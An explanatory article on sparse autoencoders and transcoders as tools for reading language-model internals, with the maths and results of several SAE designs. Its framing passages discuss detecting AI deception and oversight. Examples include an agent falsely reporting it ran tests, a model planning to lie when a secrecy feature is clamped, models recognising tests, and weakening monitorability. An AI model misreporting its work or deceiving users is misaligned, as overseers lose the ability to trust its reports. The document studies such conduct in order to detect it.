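# Sparse autoencoder features as a way to read active behaviours in language models, and the obstacles to scaling it

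## Activations, features and what it means for a behaviour to be active

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Many of these units, called latents, match ideas that a person can name, such as a city, a programming error or flattery. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model with a single layer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, and found millions of latents, including some for secrecy, manipulation and sycophantic praise. Latents like these suggest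 that one might be able to tell from a model's latents that it is deceiving someone, preparing to refuse, or treating its input as a test. Whether this is possible depends on what it means for a latent to be active, which in turn depends on how a language model stores information.

The obvious alternative is to watch what the model does. Developers who deploy a model as an agent on long tasks often have a second model review its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. Both records can be incomplete. A false answer looks the same whether the model had its facts wrong or represented the truth and gave a different answer, and good conduct looks the same whether or not the model took the task for a test. Written reasoning can distinguish these cases only if it includes the considerations that matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),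 published in December, reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains for philosophers. Each token starts as a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. The model's layers then adjust the list, one after another, to reflect the token's context. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but ends with different ones.

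The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It derives three shorter lists from each token's current list: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well a token's query matches the keys of the other tokens available to it, then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. In this way, a pronoun can pick up information from the name it refers to. An MLP layer handles each token separately. It expands the token's list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (ReLU, a common choice, sets negative entries to zero) and shrinks the result back to the original length. As a rough rule, Grindrod writes, attention passes information around and MLP layers bring new information in, though some parts of attention layers also store facts.

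Both kinds of layer read from the token's running list, and the model adds their results to it rather than overwriting it. This running list is called the residual stream.

An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, such as the residual stream halfway up or the expanded list inside an MLP layer. Activations are computed for each input, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same across inputs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between dispositional attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person keeps while asleep, and occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would hold dispositional attitudes and the activations would hold occurrent ones. Because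 an SAE reads activations, it can provide evidence about whether a model is deceiving someone now, but much less about whether it would do so in another conversation.

### Neurons, superposition and features

A single entry of an activation is a natural place to look for meaning in an MLP layer, where the non-linear function acts on each entry separately. This sets the entries apart from other directions in the space, and researchers call them neurons. The residual stream has no neurons in this strict sense, so a single entry there has no particular reason to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is true of word embeddings, and the same argument applies to the residual stream. One could scramble the entries with an invertible matrix and undo the scrambling in the weights applied to them, and the model would behave identically with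 quite different numbers inside.

Neurons do better than that, but often only slightly. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns little from seeing it fire.

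The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which builds on an assumption about features. A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's own state, that the model is thought to represent. The assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is their weighted sum:

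$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. It has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and the superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. The price is interference. With directions of length one, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$W_j\cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i\neq j} x_i\,(W_i\cdot W_j),$$

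and the sum on the right is noise from every other active feature whose direction overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare enough. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same as long as the features were almost always present. When they made the features rarer, this network began to store extra ones on overlapping directions, at first in pairs that pointed opposite ways.

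Some arithmetic in two dimensions shows why rarity matters. Arrange five feature directions like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring spoke is about 0.31, although neither neighbour is active. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false signals and keeps the true one. Now let two features be active together, with one spoke between them. Their sum points exactly along the spoke in between, and after the same clean-up the only feature that registers is one that is absent. If features seldom coincide, such errors are rare and the added capacity is worth them. (Large models have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so any single pair of directions can overlap far less.)

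It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons could also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with four equally common features, each predicting a different next token, and one neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron. In 2026 some researchers argued that single neurons are readable after all.

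The term "feature" is somewhat loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues consider several working definitions and don't commit to one. How researchers define a feature also affects whether they find a direction for it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here" and concluded that the network did not store the board linearly. The network did store it linearly, but by whether each piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent.

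Once researchers have a direction for a property, they can use it for probing or steering. A linear probe is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that scores an activation along one direction. Steering means changing an activation along a direction to see how the output changes. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) does both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. When used as probes, the resulting directions gave different readings when only the dose of a painkiller in a user's message changed from safe to dangerous. The researchers also steered the model while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" direction to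 the activations for an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Finding each of those directions required a separate set of stories. An SAE learns many directions at once from unlabelled text, one per latent. A person or, more often, another language model then writes a short label for each.

### Active as a topic, as a self-description or as a cause

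A latent labelled "deception" can be active without the model deceiving anyone, because "active" can mean quite different things. Deception is active *as a topic* when the idea occurs in the text the model is reading or writing. It is active *as a self-description* when the model represents deception as true of its own situation or conduct. It is active *as a cause* when the representation changes what the model outputs. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their own latents, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

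When a model reads a novel about a swindler, the deception latent fires where the swindler lies to a widow. Deception is then active as a topic, but this doesn't describe the model. Similarly, the texts that most strongly activate the "biding time" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet include lines of dialogue about waiting for the perfect moment for revenge. Deception may also be active as a cause. If a user asks for a summary of the novel, it will probably contain the word "liar", and the latent may have helped to put it there. The summary is still honest, because a deception latent's influence on the output does not by itself make the output deceptive.

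Next, a user asks the model to write the scene, and the model composes the swindler's lie. Deception is again a topic of the text, and its representation probably also helps cause the output, since the model has to produce a false line. It would still be wrong to describe the model as deceptive, because the swindler is deceiving the widow and the model is writing what the user asked for. An SAE may well have no latent that distinguishes the model's own deception from a character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and do not by themselves track the emotions of any particular party, including the AI assistant. If deception works the same way, an active deception latent does not show who is deceiving whom.

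Other latents can help show whether a deception latent reflects fiction or an attempt to deceive the user. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) uses an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that has one latent labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and another for the assistant actively playing a character. Both firing together would suggest fiction, but would not be conclusive. Another latent in the same set concerns instructions to keep up a roleplay by concealing that the speaker is artificial, and in that case the roleplay may itself deceive the user.

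In the last case, an agent tells its user that it ran a set of tests when it did not. The text may contain only code and a cheerful report, with nothing about lying. Internal evidence supports calling this deception only if the model represents its own report as false or misleading (deception as a self-description) and that representation helps produce the report (deception as a cause). The first condition rules out a plain mistake, and the second rules out the possibility that the latent reflects a lie the model represented as an option but did not tell.

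Self-description is the hardest of these to establish, and Chalmers explains why. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether it represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because the system might hold it as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Templeton and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet innocuous questions about itself, such as how it was doing. One latent that became active was for artificial intelligence escaping human control and threatening humanity. They caution that this does not imply malicious goals, since a model might use the same latent to explain that its training made it harmless.

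Steering gives limited evidence about causes. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy latent, holding it at five times its observed maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can produce deception, but not that it did so at ordinary strength on some earlier input. Grindrod points out that steering often needs levels a feature would not normally reach. Strong activity is also a poor guide to influence. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

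A claim such as "the model believes it is being tested" needs the same care. A latent for tests may fire because the user has pasted in a school exam, or because the model represents the current conversation as an evaluation. Even in the second case, the model may answer exactly as it would have otherwise.

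## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into latents

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation and gives each latent a number, which is zero for most latents. The decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from those numbers. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original while only a few latents are active at once. Researchers hope that, if the superposition hypothesis is right, the way to rebuild an activation with the fewest latents will use the model's own feature directions.

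### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $h$ be an activation with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary have $M$ latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. For latent $i$, the encoder computes

$$p_i = e_i\cdot(h-b)+c_i,\qquad z_i=\sigma(p_i).$$

The vector $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, and the dot product measures how far the activation points along it. The vector $b$ is a learned centre for the activations, and $c_i$ is a learned number that makes the latent easier or harder to switch on. Together they give $p_i$, the latent's input. The function $\sigma$ then sets most inputs to zero and lets no negative value through. A latent is active when its value $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder computes the reconstruction

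$$\hat h = b+\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, usually of length one. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the superposition hypothesis, with learned directions in place of unknown ones. A latent's two directions may differ, because a good detector sometimes has to lean away from other directions that overlap with its own.

Training lowers the loss

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(z).$$

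The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and those of its reconstruction. The penalty $S(z)$ grows with the activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and use $\sigma$ to limit the number of active latents.

Some algorithms find sparse combinations better than this one-layer encoder does. Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder, partly because it resembles an MLP layer. A stronger algorithm might extract information that the model's own layers could not extract from the activation, and a latent based on that information would be of little use for understanding what the model is doing.

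### One training step

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a large set of SAEs that Google released for its open Gemma 3 models. A program first runs the language model on ordinary text and collects the activations from one place in the network. It then rescales them by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is one, which lets the same training settings work at different layers.

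Each training step uses a batch of 4,096 activations. The encoder computes every latent's input, $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder rebuilds each activation from what remains. The program compares each reconstruction with the original, calculates how a small change in each of the SAE's weights would affect the loss, and shifts those weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged. It then resets every decoder direction to length one before the next batch.

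### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three latents, A, B and C, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The encoder directions equal the decoder directions, and $b$ and all the $c_i$ are zero. If the activation is $(1.2,1.6)$, which is twice C's direction, the inputs are 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and $0.6\times1.2+0.8\times1.6=2.0$ for C.

With a plain ReLU, all three latents fire. A and B together contribute $(1.2,1.6)$ and C contributes the same, so the reconstruction is $(2.4,3.2)$, twice the activation. A and B fire only because their directions overlap with C's, an effect called interference. If $\sigma$ instead sets every input below 1.7 to zero, only C fires, and the reconstruction $2.0\times(0.6,0.8)$ equals the activation exactly.

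However, A at 1.2 and B at 1.6, with C at zero, would also rebuild the activation exactly. Only a preference for sparsity favours using C, which needs one active latent instead of two and a total activity of 2.0 instead of 2.8. C is the right answer if the model has a single feature along C, but not if it has two separate features that happened to occur together on this token.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

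The penalty could be the number of active latents, known as the L0 norm of $z$, but gradient-based training can't optimize this count directly because small changes, such as lowering a latent from 2.0 to 1.9, don't affect it. The early SAEs therefore combined a ReLU with the L1 penalty, $S(z)=\sum_i z_i$, which falls whenever any active latent falls and so pushes weak ones to zero. However, halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of each decoder direction at one prevents this.

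A more stubborn fault is shrinkage. Suppose that the encoder in the example has silenced A and B, and that $\lambda=0.4$. If C takes the value $a$, the loss is

$$(2-a)^2+0.4a,$$

which is lowest where $2(2-a)=0.4$, at $a=1.8$. The loss there is 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct value of 2. Training thus makes C read 10% too low, and the number of active latents is no smaller for it. For a latent firing alone with a correct value of $t$, the same sum gives $t-0.2$. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, and those at 0.2 or below disappear.

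Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and adjusted only the latents' values to reduce the reconstruction error. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, as expected if training had shrunk them.

### Gated SAEs

In a ReLU encoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty, so Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separate the two in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated SAE computes a gate $g_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$ for each latent, using the same encoder direction but separate scales and offsets. The latent's value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$ if $g_i$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the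 L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $g_i$.

An on-off gate passes no gradient back, so training adds a loss term that pushes the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation alone, through a frozen copy of the decoder. The SAE's part of each training step then takes about 50% more compute. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active latents to reconstruct activations similarly well.

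The researchers also tried a fix that took less compute. They took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions, and learned a correction to the scale and offset of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAE, which suggests that the L1 penalty had worsened the learned directions as well as lowered the latents' values.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest inputs to the latents for each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. Without the penalty, the values it keeps are not shrunk. The researcher also chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

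TopK's weakness is that it keeps the same number of latents, $k$, for every token. In the worked example, $k=1$ keeps only C and is exactly right, but $k=2$ also keeps B at 1.6 and gives the reconstruction $(1.2,3.2)$. Training would adjust the encoder's weights to limit this error, but some tokens will still carry more than $k$ features and others fewer.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit on active latents to a whole batch. With $k=32$ and 4,096 activations, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest latent values across the batch. In one trained SAE, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with the fewest included the marker that opens a text, before the model has read any of it.

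When the autoencoder is in use, a latent's activity on one sentence should not depend on which other sentences are in the batch, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the shared budget with a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest value that survives in each of a number of batches, average these values, and set anything below the average to zero.

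### JumpReLU

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs that learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. An input above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero.

A ReLU can act like a threshold if the offset $c_i$ is negative, but the offset also lowers every value that remains above zero. In the example, B needs an offset of $-1.6$ to be zero on $(1.2,1.6)$. On the activation $(0,2)$, where B should be 2.0 and the other latents zero, that offset reduces B to 0.4. A threshold of 1.7 works for both activations. On $(0,2)$ the inputs are 0, 2.0 and 1.6, so only B passes the threshold, and it keeps its full value.

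JumpReLU SAEs use the L0 count itself as the penalty, which brings back the problem of the missing gradient. For a single activation, a tiny change in a threshold nearly always changes nothing. Averaged over many activations it does make a difference, because a few of them have inputs right at the threshold. The gradient of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i}=(C_i-\lambda)\,q_i(\theta_i).$$

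Here $q_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold, and $C_i$ is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off there. Switching the latent off also removes a penalty of $\lambda$, so training raises the threshold if $C_i$ is less than $\lambda$ and lowers it if $C_i$ is greater.

To estimate this gradient, the program replaces the jump with a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$, but it keeps the true jump for all other calculations. This method is called a straight-through estimator. Only inputs within the ramp affect the threshold, so a very small $\varepsilon$ makes the estimate noisy and a large one makes it biased. Both *Jumping Ahead* and *Gemma Scope 2* set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 on rescaled activations.

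With $\lambda=0.4$ again, a latent that fires alone along a correct direction is worth keeping if its squared value exceeds 0.4, which means a value above about 0.63. C is well above this and stays at 2.0, whereas the L1 penalty would have lowered it to 1.8. When a latent fires only through overlap, as A and B did, switching it off reduces the error, so training pushes its threshold even higher.

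With this penalty, a researcher who wants a particular number of active latents has to try several values of $\lambda$. McDougall and colleagues avoid this by penalising the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Three measures describe how well an SAE does its job. L0, in this use, is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

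$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 for one that always outputs the mean activation. Some researchers instead report explained variance, which is one minus this fraction.

Neither number measures how the language model uses the activation. A small error in something that later layers need can harm the model's predictions more than a large error in something they ignore. The third measure is therefore the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

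Researchers often convert this rise into a percentage called "loss recovered", on which the original activation scores 100% and an activation of all zeros scores 0%. This percentage can make an SAE look much better than it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the normal loss of Google's Gemma-7B is 2.54. At one layer, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 19.59, but zeroing the MLP output raises it only to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.10 to the loss would therefore recover 99.4% at the residual stream and about 31% at the MLP output. When Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

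How sparsity rules compare also depends on the measure. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss less than gated SAEs did, and no more than TopK SAEs. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried. However, it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents per token.

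### Two early studies of language models

In the 1990s, neuroscientists studied vision by rebuilding signals from a few elements of a large dictionary. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied this idea to the residual stream of a language model. Two studies from the autumn of 2023 then used SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty to test whether the resulting latents were easier to interpret than single entries of an activation.

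Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 described what each latent responded to, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored each latent by how well these predictions matched its actual activity. Latents scored higher than single entries of the activation, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods, but the advantage almost vanished in the last layer.

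They also tested whether latents affect the model's output, using sentences where the model has to complete "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Replacing a few latents' values with those from a sentence about someone else moved the predictions towards the other name. This took fewer replacements than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The reconstructions were rough, and substituting them for the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

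Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One author rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a guess. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. A second model trained from a different random start yielded a very similar latent. The dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, measured against zeroing the MLP layer, and a much larger dictionary recovered 94.5%.

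Bricken and colleagues had also looked for a single number that measured whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on several signals, including their own reading of the latents.

### Why a good score does not show that latents match features

Two dictionaries can give identical reconstructions from quite different latents. With the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the activation $(1.2,1.6)$ has latents 1.2 and 1.6. Rotating both directions by the same angle, to $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, changes the latents to 2.0 and 0. Both pairs of directions perfectly reconstruct this activation and every other one in the plane. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that in linear autoencoders, any rotation of the latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged but may spread what one latent captured across several.

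Sparsity excludes most such rotations because they make too many latents active, but it does not guarantee that the remaining dictionary is the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of a dictionary large enough to have a latent for every possible activation. It would make no errors with only one active latent per token, but its latents would reveal no structure. The trade-off between sparsity and error does not identify a correct setting either. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the error changed smoothly, with no kink to suggest a natural number of active latents.

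Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, scores how closely the decoder directions match the true ones and how many latents are duplicates that track the same feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations in which a few features were common and most were rare. All four types of SAE tested explained 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

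TopK is not simply the best rule, because its performance can depend heavily on $k$, and nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with $k=20$ but 23.4% with $k=50$.

In *Sanity Checks*, almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. This follows from the loss, since a latent for a common feature reduces the error on many more tokens than a latent for a rare one. Most SAEs train on web text, where a model's representation of its own answer as false is probably rare. An SAE could score very well on all three measures and still have no latent for that representation.

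## Dictionaries for the residual stream, MLP layers and attention

An SAE can read any vector that a language model computes, and the choice of vector limits what its latents can reveal. Researchers usually count an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one numbered layer. If a token's residual stream is $r$ when it enters, the numbered layer computes

$$r_{\text{mid}}=r+a,\qquad r_{\text{next}}=r_{\text{mid}}+m,$$

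where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. SAEs on the residual stream usually read $r_{\text{next}}$, the running total. SAEs on MLP outputs read $m$, and SAEs on attention read either $a$ or the vector from which the model computes $a$. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for all three sites at every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### The residual stream

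The residual stream accumulates what every earlier layer has added, so an SAE trained on it can pick up a property regardless of which component computed it. This makes it a natural first place to look for a behaviour such as treating the input as a test, because the layer that computes it isn't known in advance. The latents for secrecy and sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, came from the residual stream about halfway through the model.

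The drawback of the residual stream is that, as a running total, it does not show which layer added what. A latent active after layer 30 may reflect something layer 30 computed, or something layer 8 wrote and later layers left in place. For the same reason, dictionaries trained at different layers overlap. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites evidence that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while those on neighbouring MLP layers learn different ones.

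Reconstruction errors also do more damage in the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs at all three sites left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained, but residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss the most. The difference may come from how much each SAE reconstructs. Suppose the stream is the sum of 40 unrelated additions of equal size. An SAE that misses 20% of the variance in the stream loses as much variance as eight whole additions, while one that misses 20% of a single MLP output loses a fifth of one addition and leaves the rest of the stream untouched. The larger rise in loss is therefore a poor reason to prefer MLP or attention SAEs for reading a behaviour, since they do less harm partly because they cover less of what the model has computed.

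### MLP outputs and transcoders

An SAE on the MLP output decomposes what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream for one token. The early study of a one-layer model by Bricken and colleagues instead used the larger vector of neuron activations inside the layer. A latent in the MLP output helps locate where the model computed something, but does not show how. To work that out, a researcher has to connect the latent to earlier ones through the MLP layer's neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function.

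Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the difficulty with a latent for Polish surnames that feeds into a latent after the MLP layer. A researcher can show that the first latent matters on one input by changing it there, but this doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. The link between the two latents depends on which neurons are active, which varies by input.

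A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP layer instead of its output. It takes the vector $x$ that the MLP layer reads and predicts the vector $m$ that the layer adds:

$$z_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat m=b+\sum_i z_i v_i.$$

A transcoder's formula is almost the same as an SAE's, but training makes $\hat m$ approximate the MLP layer's output rather than the transcoder's input. The trained transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the layer.

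Links between transcoders in different layers are easy to calculate. When latent $i$ in an earlier transcoder is active, it adds $z_iv_i$ to the residual stream. A latent $j$ in a later transcoder measures the stream along its encoder direction $e'_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$, on the same token, is therefore

$$z_i\,(v_i\cdot e'_j).$$

If the dot product is 0.5 and latent $i$ has a value of 3, latent $j$ receives 1.5 from it. The value of $i$ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. This simple version leaves out the model's rescaling of the stream before each MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to measure how strongly each token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary would directly activate a given latent. For one latent in the first layer, the top tokens included "owsky",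 "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Before anyone had looked at passages in which the latent was active, these tokens suggested that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Transcoder latents seem to be at least as readable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and in 38 of 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP input. However, Paulo and colleagues found that plain transcoders were less faithful to Pythia-160M, raising its loss somewhat more than SAEs on the MLP output did.

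Paulo and colleagues addressed this with the skip transcoder, which adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the prediction. Part of what an MLP layer does is close to linear, so a single matrix can handle that part without using up latents. On Gemma 2 2B, with 131,072 latents of which 32 were active per token, a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. Its labels were also slightly better. Using only a latent's label, a language model correctly predicted whether the latent was active in a passage 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the SAE. However, whatever passes through the skip matrix has no latents or labels, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that matrix to later work.

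None of these results shows that a transcoder finds the units that the MLP layer uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let each MLP layer use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons on any token, so every MLP output is the sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time. They matched each true vector to the closest learned direction and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. The cosine averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

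Korznikov and colleagues argue that the SAE did worse because its task is less constrained. Its input already contains the vector it has to rebuild, so although it could have learned the correct dictionary, it can also rebuild the vector from any other convenient set of directions. A transcoder also has to predict from the layer's input which directions should be active, and that rules out many wrong answers. The transcoder's design resembles that of the layer it imitated, which may have helped, but it still outperformed the SAE when the researchers changed the sparsity rule so that the two no longer matched. Still, the typical direction was about 45 degrees off (a cosine of 0.709), even in a small model built to suit the method.

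### Attention outputs

Transcoders work on one token at a time, so tracing how information moves between tokens requires a dictionary for attention. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs into one vector, $u$, and multiplies it by a matrix to get $a$.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE per layer on $u$, rather than one per head, because several heads may represent a feature together. They used $u$ rather than $a$ because each segment of $u$ belongs to a known head, whereas the final matrix mixes the heads in $a$.

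This lets a researcher trace a latent to heads in two ways. The first uses only the weights. The decoder direction $v_i$ of a latent splits into one segment per head, and the share of head $k$ is

$$\frac{\lVert v_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert v_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

In a layer with three heads and segments of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first head's share is 60%. The other way uses the activations on a particular text. The latent's input is a dot product with $u$, so it is a sum of contributions from the heads. Each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so the same calculation shows which earlier token supplied the information.

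Three families of latents turned up in every model that Kissane and colleagues studied:

- *Induction* latents predict that a sequence will repeat. After "blackboard" has occurred once, one such latent is active on the next "black" and raises the probability of "board". There were hundreds of these, each for a different next token.
- *Local context* latents track something about the current stretch of text, such as being inside a question.
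- *High-level context* latents track what a passage is about, such as pets.

All of them carry earlier information forward, as expected of attention. The researchers could interpret about 80% of the latents they sampled in GPT-2 Small. They examined one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, where they could interpret 66% of the sampled latents and the reconstructions recovered 75% of the loss.

They also looked at the ten latents with the largest share for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do more than one job. This is a reason not to treat heads as units of meaning, as polysemanticity is for neurons.

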